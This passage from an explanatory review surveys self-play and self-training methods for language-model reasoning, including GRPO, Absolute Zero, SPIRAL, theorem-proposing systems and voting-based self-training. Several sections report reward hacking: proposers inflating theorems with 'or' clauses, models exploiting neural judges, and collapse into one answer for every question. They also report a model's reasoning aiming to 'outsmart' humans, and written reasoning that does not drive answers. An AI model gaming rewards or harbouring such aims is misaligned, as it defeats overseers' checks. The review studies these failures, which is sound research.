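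| Test | R1-Zero | After the first examples | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a comparison of general answers | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

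The added examples and rewards helped most with general answers and, by the end, with programming. R1-Zero still scored higher on the olympiad and the science questions. This fits the researchers' view that imitating human-style reasoning can limit a model, but the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

### How a group-relative update works

R1-Zero learned with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. If the model samples $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

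$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are right and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages of the two right answers add up to the same size as those of the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

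If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. R1-Zero sampled 16 answers per question. If the model solves a question one time in ten, a group of 16 will contain both right and wrong answers about 81% of the time. This falls to 15% for a question it solves one time in a hundred, and to under 2% for one it solves one time in a thousand. Mixed groups are just as rare for questions that the model nearly always gets right.

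GRPO also limits how much the model changes. It restricts the credit for changing an answer's probability in a single update and penalises differences from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed the changes without keeping the model close to its starting point.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brings back STaR's hints to deal with groups that contain no right answer. The method shows a copy of the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. That copy, with the successful reasoning in its prompt, then acts as a teacher. The model being trained writes its own answer without the hint and learns to match the teacher's probability for each next token. This gives a signal at every token, whereas GRPO gives one number for the whole answer.

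After ten hours of training on chemistry questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% with this method and 73.9% with GRPO. In biology, physics and materials science, the advantage was only 0.9 to 2.3 points. These are the best test scores from any point in training, so they probably overstate the performance of all the methods slightly. The method also still needs questions with known answers.

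### Whether tree search can work on text

GRPO gives a whole answer one score, whereas search gave AlphaGo Zero a separate training target for each move. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he ran into this difference when he mistakenly trained his own Go program to imitate the moves of whichever side won. Its results against KataGo rose to about 50% and then stopped improving.

Jang's explanation was that most moves in a won game are no better than usual. Suppose two equal players meet in 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 of them because of a single unusually good move. That player made 7,650 moves in the games it won, and imitating all of them gives the good move very little weight. More games help, as does comparing each result with what the player would normally achieve, which is what the advantages in GRPO are for. But the noise grows with the length of the game, and a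 long piece of reasoning can have far more tokens than a game of Go has moves.

It would therefore be useful to search over reasoning steps as Go programs search over moves. Jang and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, discussed two obstacles:

- *Breadth.* A Go position has at most 361 places to play, but a piece of reasoning can continue in a practically unlimited number of ways. AlphaGo Zero's search decides where to look by counting how often it has tried each move. A language model will almost never write the same long step twice, so nearly every count stays at zero or one and says little about where to look next.
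- *Depth.* A Go program can stop partway through a line of play because its network estimates who is winning. It is much harder to estimate whether half-finished reasoning will lead to the right answer, so a search often has to continue to the end to learn anything.

A search could also favour steps that look obviously correct but do not lead to a solution. Jang does not rule out using search, and thinks it may work better in mathematics than in a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often tell which paths look promising and back out of the others. Models like R1-Zero already do something loosely similar when they abandon one approach and try another within a single answer.

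In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) instead kept the search inside board games, where it works, and turned its records into text. They trained a program by self-play on each of four small games, including Connect Four. The program ran 50 simulations at each selected position. The researchers converted the result into a short explanation that compares the chosen move with an alternative and follows both to their consequences. They checked each line of play by replaying it in the game, and added questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

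The language model then learned much as in Shi and colleagues' method. It wrote its own answers while a fixed copy of itself, with the search explanation in its prompt, acted as the teacher. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with explanations from a simple rule-based player that did no search. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems not used in training.

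| Model | Before training | Control without search | Search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The control accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in the first row, so most of the gain in mathematics didn't depend on search. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained as an assistant, so it may have learned general habits from either kind of text, such as working through a problem and putting the answer in the required place. The model that already wrote long reasoning barely improved, and Llama didn't improve at all.

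The evidence that search helped is somewhat better in games. On games outside the training set, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% of the time before training, 35% with the control and 45% with the search records. But for Llama, the control and the search records gave identical results in games too.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All of these training loops reward the final answer in the hope that the model will learn the steps in between, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes for DeepSeek's training.

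The share of correct answers reached through bad reasoning depends partly on how easy the answers are to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 80. With five options per question, it guesses 16 correctly, so 16 of the 36 solutions that pass the check, or 44%, contain worthless reasoning. With true-or-false questions, the share is 67%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, the share is well under 1%. A model can still reach such an answer through bad reasoning, for example by making two errors that cancel out.

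Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem on CommonsenseQA. Some of the model's explanations asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question, without saying why. They also tried to get more correct solutions by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the trained models were worse. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless.

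Hints can add to the problem, because a model given the answer can write a justification for it even if the steps are wrong. In early trials, Singh and colleagues found that hints led to many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, so they didn't use hints. They sampled at a temperature that had harmed STaR, but their models still improved. Their models were much larger and the answers to their problems were harder to guess, either of which might explain the different result.

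Even sound-looking reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. For the first, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its eventual answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning and $T$ is the full length, the causal importance of the reasoning is

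$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures the difference between two probabilities. A value near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. For the second measure, sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

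Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding it only for its answers. Accuracy improved, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. On a matrix puzzle, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan, with none of the operations carried out.

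The study shows that a rising score is not enough evidence that a model has learned to reason in the way its text suggests. It does not show that most of the reasoning large models write has no effect on their answers. The main experiments used a small model, and some of the tasks were evidently easy enough to solve without writing anything down. A model is more likely to need its written working on a hard mathematics problem.

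Two remedies worked in the experiments. One was to train the model on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, which restores some of the human guidance that R1-Zero was trained without. The other was to reward causal importance and sufficiency along with the answer, which kept accuracy about the same. Because a neural network judges sufficiency, longer training might teach a model to exploit the judge, as DeepSeek found with other neural judges.

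### What people still supply

These loops use much less human-written reasoning than ordinary training on worked solutions, but far more human input than AlphaGo Zero.

| System | Problems and answers from people | Worked examples | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None, only the rules of Go | None | Random weights |
| STaR, CommonsenseQA | 9,741 questions with answers | 10 | GPT-J |
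| ReST-EM, mathematics | 7,500 problems with answers | A few, in the prompt | PaLM 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mathematics, coding and logic questions with answers or tests | None | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

The largest human contribution came through the starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these deliberately. So "Zero" means that the reinforcement learning stage used no worked solutions, whereas AlphaGo Zero was never trained on human games. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly brings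 out those already in the starting model.

People also decide what counts as correct. Guo and colleagues had no reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing, so they used human annotation. They also limited reinforcement learning on these tasks to a few hundred updates, because longer training against a neural judge led the model to exploit the reward.

Training can work with fairly few problems. Singh and colleagues got significant gains from only 1,000 MATH questions, since a model can write many solutions to each. But a fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model gets more and more of the questions right on every attempt, and the rest may be so hard that every attempt fails. To keep learning, the model needs new problems that it solves only some of the time, written by people or by a model.

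## Language models that set their own problems for a program to check

A language model can write new problems much faster than people can, but many are useless for training because they are so easy that the solver never fails, are impossible, or have no definite answer. A code interpreter or proof checker can determine which answers are correct. To get the difficulty right, most systems reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds.

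### Rewarding tasks of middling difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the solver make several attempts at each proposed task. If $s$ is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula seems to favour the hardest task that the solver can ever get right, but a very hard task usually defeats every attempt and earns nothing. If the solver's chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ independent attempts, the average reward is

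$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right 1% of the time receives an average reward of 0.07. The average reward peaks at 0.65 when the success rate is about 26%, then falls to 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a success rate of about 6%, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the tasks become.

This reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds. A task that needs a new idea can therefore get the same reward as one that is merely tedious, such as a long multiplication that the solver sometimes gets wrong.

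### Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, one language model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task is built from a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. As in the coding experiments of Liu, Qi and colleagues, the solver sees part of this and must supply the rest: the output (deduction), an input that produces the output (abduction), or the program, given some inputs with their outputs and a short description (induction).

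Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number and the input is 472. In the deduction task, the solver has to find the output, 13. In the abduction task, the solver is given 13 and has to find an input that produces it, which can be 472, 85 or any other number whose digits add up to 13. In the induction task, the solver sees pairs such as 472 and 13 and has to write the program. That program is then tested on pairs the solver has not seen, so a program that only lists the known answers fails.

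The Python interpreter checks the task as well as the answer. It runs the proposed program once to check that the program returns something without an error, and again to check that the output stays the same, since a program with random results would have no fixed answer. The output becomes the answer key, so the proposer can set a task that it cannot solve.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. For each new task, the proposer received a few of its earlier tasks and had to write a different one. The table shows average scores on three programming tests and six mathematics tests, none of which the model trained on.

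| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| The same, after training on 57,000 curated problems (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

The coder model's 50.4% was the highest average among the models of this size in the comparison, ahead of those trained on thousands of curated problems. But it was trained from a different starting model than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Training on curated problems gave slightly better results than Absolute Zero when both started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Some individual scores also depend on very few questions. On the 2024 AIME, the coder model rose from 6.7% to 20% by solving six of the 30 problems instead of two.

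The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, because the training tasks were all about Python programs. Models trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, but most of them started from Qwen's assistant version, which already scored 37.0%. The two that started from the coder version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, far less than the 15.2 points from Absolute Zero. The coder model trained with Absolute Zero finished only slightly above the assistant version, so part of its gain may come from mathematics it already knew but had not been using well.

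Larger coder models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, while training it on human mathematics problems raised its score by 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the ordinary 7-billion-weight model with parts of the method removed. The full method gave an average score of 46.8%. The average fell to 43.3% with deduction tasks alone, to 43.8% without earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt, and to 45.4% when they trained only the solver and relied on prompting for the proposer. Most of the seven-point gain therefore came from a varied supply of checked tasks, and the proposer's reward added relatively little.

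The interpreter checks only the answers, so the model can write anything in the reasoning that precedes them. In one case, the Llama model's reasoning included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### Learning from simple games

In a game, the rules decide who won and the opponent supplies the difficulty, so self-play doesn't need a proposer. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that plays simple games against itself also gets better at mathematics. The model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small negotiation game, and wrote out its reasoning before each move.

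Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet will lose a showdown, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one. Even this small game requires a player to compare cases and work out expected values.

Because one set of weights plays both sides, any advantage of one side distorts the reward. The researchers therefore keep a running average $b$ of the results for each game and each side, and train on

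$$A = R - b$$

where $R$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the player who moves first averages 0.3 and the other averages −0.3, a win counts for 0.7 when moving first and 1.3 when moving second. Without this correction the model stopped reasoning within about 200 updates. Its reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

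The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, taken from the March 2026 revision of the paper. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
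| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play helped every model more than imitation did, but only the base models gained much. The two models that had already been trained as assistants or on long reasoning gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so the other two games added about one point. A three-card game can hardly contain much mathematics, so the model may mostly have learned to work through a problem before answering. Molfetta and colleagues found support for this reading when the same base model gained almost ten points in mathematics from the explanations of a simple rule-based player.

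Liu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the model's reasoning to look for habits that might have transferred from games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the game records and 28% of the solutions. The labels show that similar habits appeared in both settings, but they are weaker evidence that learning those habits in games caused the better mathematics scores.

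The choice of opponent did matter. A model that trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to 62.5% of them, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model. Training against random moves led to collapse. Even with self-play, the gains levelled off in longer runs, perhaps because the games were so small.

*SPADE* lets the model write the games as well. As the designer, the model writes a whole environment as a Python program, with rules, changing states and a reward, and as the agent, it acts in that environment. The designer also writes a hint, and its reward is the difference between the agent's results with and without the hint. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the designer's reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible environment, because the hint doesn't help, and for a trivial one, because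 the agent doesn't need it. This difference is more informative than a solve rate, but it doesn't prove that a task is useful. For example, a game about guessing an arbitrary secret number would produce a large difference if the hint gave the number away.

With a model of 30 billion weights, the method scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best alternative with a fixed set of environments across eight tests in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. It added 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of using software tools. When designing environments, the model started from documents in a large text collection, a step the researchers found critical.

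### Proposing theorems

Proposing problems is easier in formal mathematics than in most other fields. The proposer only has to write a statement, because the proof checker can verify any attempted proof.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) used this approach because, in expert iteration on hard theorems, the prover almost never succeeds and so has little to learn from. At one point in the experiments, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems were correct. By contrast, the prover proved at least 47% of the theorems that the proposer wrote.

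Dong and Ma's proposer, which they call a conjecturer, takes a theorem with its proof and one lemma used in that proof, and writes a related theorem. They train it on the proposals that the prover solves in at most a quarter of its attempts, provided that the proof uses the lemma. They drop the 20% of proposals with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, to discourage needlessly complicated theorems. They also give more weight to proposals that resemble the theorems still unproved, to keep the proposals from converging on one topic.

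After about 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000. Dong and Ma report in the published version that the previous best result, from expert iteration, was 13.1%. That result came from another team's system, so comparing the two percentages does not isolate the effect of the proposer. Their experiments in Isabelle, another proof language, are a fairer test because the methods started from the same partly trained models. In those experiments, self-play improved faster than expert iteration or repeated sampling.

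The precautions only partly worked. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the proposals still tended to cluster on particular topics even when the starting theorems were diverse, and the changing mixture of problems made training unstable. Dong and Ma dealt with the instability by training the final model afresh on the proofs they had collected.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats the proposer and the prover as partners with different roles, and analyses when the pair can expand the set of theorems it can prove.

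AlphaProof generates problems with a narrower aim, to help it solve a particular hard one. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system first learned from millions of problems that software had translated from ordinary language into Lean. When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates millions of variants of it, practises on them and then returns to the original. For a claim about all whole numbers, a useful variant might cover only even numbers or add an assumption. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) reported as silver-medal standard.

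*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) also trained on generated problems of rising difficulty, and learned to correct its proofs using the checker's error messages. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which describes a system built on this prover, reports that the version with 8 billion weights proved 84.6% of miniF2F, a standard set of mostly competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. That was better than a DeepSeek prover with 671 billion weights. It also reports that a larger version solved 86 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university competition, where STP had solved eight of 644. The provers had different starting models and training, so these results don't show how much the generated problems contributed.

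### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues studied what happens to a proposer during a long training run, and added a third role, the guide, to keep it useful. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter prover. The solver tries to prove theorems, the proposer writes a simpler related theorem for each one still unsolved, and the guide rates the proposals.

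The researchers used 3,323 theorems in Lean, from school to undergraduate level. They had removed theorems that earlier provers found easy, and had used other models to remove those that were probably false because of a translation error. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem and every proposal eight times, then trained on its correct proofs of those it had solved four times or fewer.

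The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. One is $1-s$, as in Absolute Zero, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of the batch. The other is the guide's score:

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}))$$

Relevance to the unsolved theorem is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem being scored has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

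Suppose a proposal has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions. Its guide score is 6, and if the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The solver might prove a proposal that joins several unrelated claims with "or" only once in eight attempts, which would earn 0.875 from the solve rate alone. With the guide, the proposal's complexity makes its guide score zero, so the reward is also zero.

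After 6.3 million generated attempts, well over a thousand per theorem, the solver exceeded the pass@4 score of the related 671-billion-weight model. This shows how much a small model can improve by practicing on a fixed set of theorems, but not how well it can prove new ones.

The comparison with plain reinforcement learning on the same model is more informative about the proposer. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unsolved after 4 million attempts. SGS solved about 130 of these, almost 10%, in a run of 8 million attempts. The comparison somewhat favors SGS, because its run was twice as long and because the subset includes only theorems that plain reinforcement learning had failed to solve. A second run of plain reinforcement learning might have solved a few by luck.

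To compare the long-run prospects of each method, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of attempts, $R_0$ is the starting share, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the halfway point, and $B$ sets how quickly the curve rises. The ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, a reported 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning.

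### What happens without the guide

When the researchers removed the guide and kept everything else the same, the proposer learned to exploit its reward. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of parts joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part, so a long statement like this can look complicated and still be provable some of the time. These theorems earned the proposer its reward and gave the solver many more provable problems to train on, but they taught the solver little that helped with the targets.

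The fitted ceiling without the guide was 65.5%, only 1.6 points below the full method's. When the researchers refitted the SGS curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points. If the other fit is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference. This estimate excludes variation between training runs. The full method's lead at every point in training is better evidence that the guide helps.

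Showing the proposer the target theorems mattered more than using the guide. In one version, the proposer saw no unsolved theorem and only had to write an interesting one, with a reward based solely on the solve rate. It produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better on the targets than with plain reinforcement learning.

A simple way to prevent a proposer from exploiting its reward is to keep the proposer fixed, as AlphaProof does with the Gemini model that writes its variants. In SGS, a fixed proposer gave better results than plain reinforcement learning but worse results than a trained proposer, even one without the guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote, so fewer of them were useful.

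The proposer can also lose its reward when the solver's outputs vary too little. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its policy soon became nearly deterministic, a failure called entropy collapse. The solver then proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the final result was no better than CISPO without a proposer.

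The system had more help than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's scoring rules after a long trial run, in which they repeatedly read the proposed theorems, identified flaws and told the guide to penalise them. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would format its scores correctly. The guide stayed fixed during the main run, but the researchers expect harder problems to require one that learns which proposals help.

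### Starting from random weights

All these systems start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random weights. One network, the generator, writes short programs. A computer runs them, and the other network, the learner, tries to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it. The programming language is so simple that every string of instructions runs, and in principle it can express any computation.

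A reward for difficulty fails here, because a program can make its output as hard to predict as it likes by inserting random bytes. The researchers therefore reward outputs that teach more of what the learner has recently been able to learn. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r = \left|\nabla L(y)\cdot(\theta_{\text{then}} - \theta_{\text{now}})\right|$$

The gradient $\nabla L(y)$ describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict output $y$ better. The bracket is the change in the weights since halfway through training so far. (The full formula also scales each weight by the size of its training step.)

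Suppose a network has two weights, and training has recently moved them by 3 and 0. An output that would move them by 2 and 1 gets a reward of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. One that would move them by 0 and 4 gets a reward of 0, although it would change the network more. An output that the learner already predicts well has a gradient near zero, so it gets little reward. Random bytes can have a large gradient, but that gradient should rarely point in the direction of lasting progress. Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale.

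The generator soon wrote programs for recognisable sequences. By round 512 it had written one for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one. New learners trained on programs from later in the run learned more structure, as measured by epiplexity, and predicted real data better than those trained on earlier programs. In the coding experiments of Liu, Qi and colleagues, by contrast, epiplexity rose and then fell.

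The main test was to predict real text, images, speech, music and DNA without any training on them. The error fell steadily as the researchers increased the computation for self-play. For text, ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the error above the fitted minimum, compared with roughly 10% to 20% in published results for models that train on real data. Despite this larger reduction, self-play has a higher minimum error because the learner has never seen a fact about the world or a word of any language.

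Learning which programs to write was important, since training on random programs from the same language led to much slower improvement. Training on artificial sentences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but much worse for images, music and speech. Given enough examples in its input, the self-play learner could also do new tasks, such as reversing a string, with almost perfect accuracy. The researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, so the system was not completely isolated from natural data.

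All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, less than a two-hundredth the size of the main Absolute Zero models, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes. Self-play did speed up later training on real data. On a set of sound recordings, a network that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens to converge, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights, not counting the self-play itself. By the end of training on real data, most of the accuracy advantage from self-play had disappeared.

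## Language models that judge their own answers

Code interpreters and proof checkers can check only a small part of what people reason about. For other tasks, a model can train without an answer key if the reward comes from the model itself. Some methods reward the most common answer among the model's samples, and others have a model grade each answer. Both often work at first, but training raises whatever the reward measures, and agreement or grades can rise while the answers get worse.

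### Voting as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on a test's questions without using the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and used the most common one as the answer key. Each answer received a self-consistency reward, which was 1 if it matched the key and 0 if it didn't. They then trained the model on 32 of the answers with GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, and took a new vote with the updated model in the next pass.

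The true answers were used only to measure the result. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after 80 passes through its 30 questions, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems after ten passes. Accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on graduate-level science questions. The model also improved on tests it had not trained on. A single answer from the trained model was right more often than a vote among 64 answers from the original, so the model had learned to do more than repeat its old majority answers.

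Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH problems but 36% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and many may have hit the 3,072-token limit before they were finished. After training, its answers to these problems averaged 624 tokens, and it solved 71% of them.

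On AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose all 64 answers to a question are wrong and the most common one appears 11 times. Those 11 answers wrongly get a reward of 1, but the other 53 correctly get 0, so 83% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues give this as one reason TTRL works on hard questions. It is only a partial explanation, because training also makes the mistake shared by the 11 rewarded answers more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by using an outside tool to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

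### Why long training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections and tested it on contest questions that weren't in them. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the collections, voting worked about as well as training with the true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of the level reached by training with the true answers, and then collapsed.

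After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy maximizes a self-consistency reward. If every sample ends with "1", the majority answer is 1 and every sample receives the full reward, whatever the question.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this reward leads. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward for that answer, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

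$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for departing from the current model. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, for example, a probability of 40% grows to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, right or wrong, its probability approaches 100%. He and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards for the model's confidence in its own text, which also sharpen the preferences that the model started with.

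They then compared five such rewards on a model with 1.7 billion weights. Accuracy rose and later fell under nearly all the settings they tried, but the failures differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Voting was among the slowest to fail, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

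The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, to see what happens to individual answers. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's answer was right, and only made the model more confident in it.

In runs of 600 updates, training by voting remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model's answers to each question soon agree, so all the rewards are equal and learning stops. On a large set, they suggest, new questions keep producing disagreement, and the model can easily remove it by giving every question the same answer. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on one test at a time, didn't collapse.

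In an extreme test, He and colleagues trained the model on its own majority answers to 32 problems, picked because those answers were almost always wrong. The model became surer of its mistakes on these problems but still improved on two mathematics contests. It can hardly have learned anything true from the wrong answers, so the gain must have come from more general changes, perhaps in how it laid out its work. Some models improve even with random rewards. A rise in test scores after self-training is therefore weak evidence that the model's majority answers were reliable.

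Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- They set aside 1% of the problems with true answers and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. This made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model then kept improving through three passes and reached about the level that true answers gave on the full set. Choosing the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most worked for this, so the selection needed no true answers.

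Still, the last remedy keeps to problems on which the model's first opinion is probably right, which limits how far it can go.

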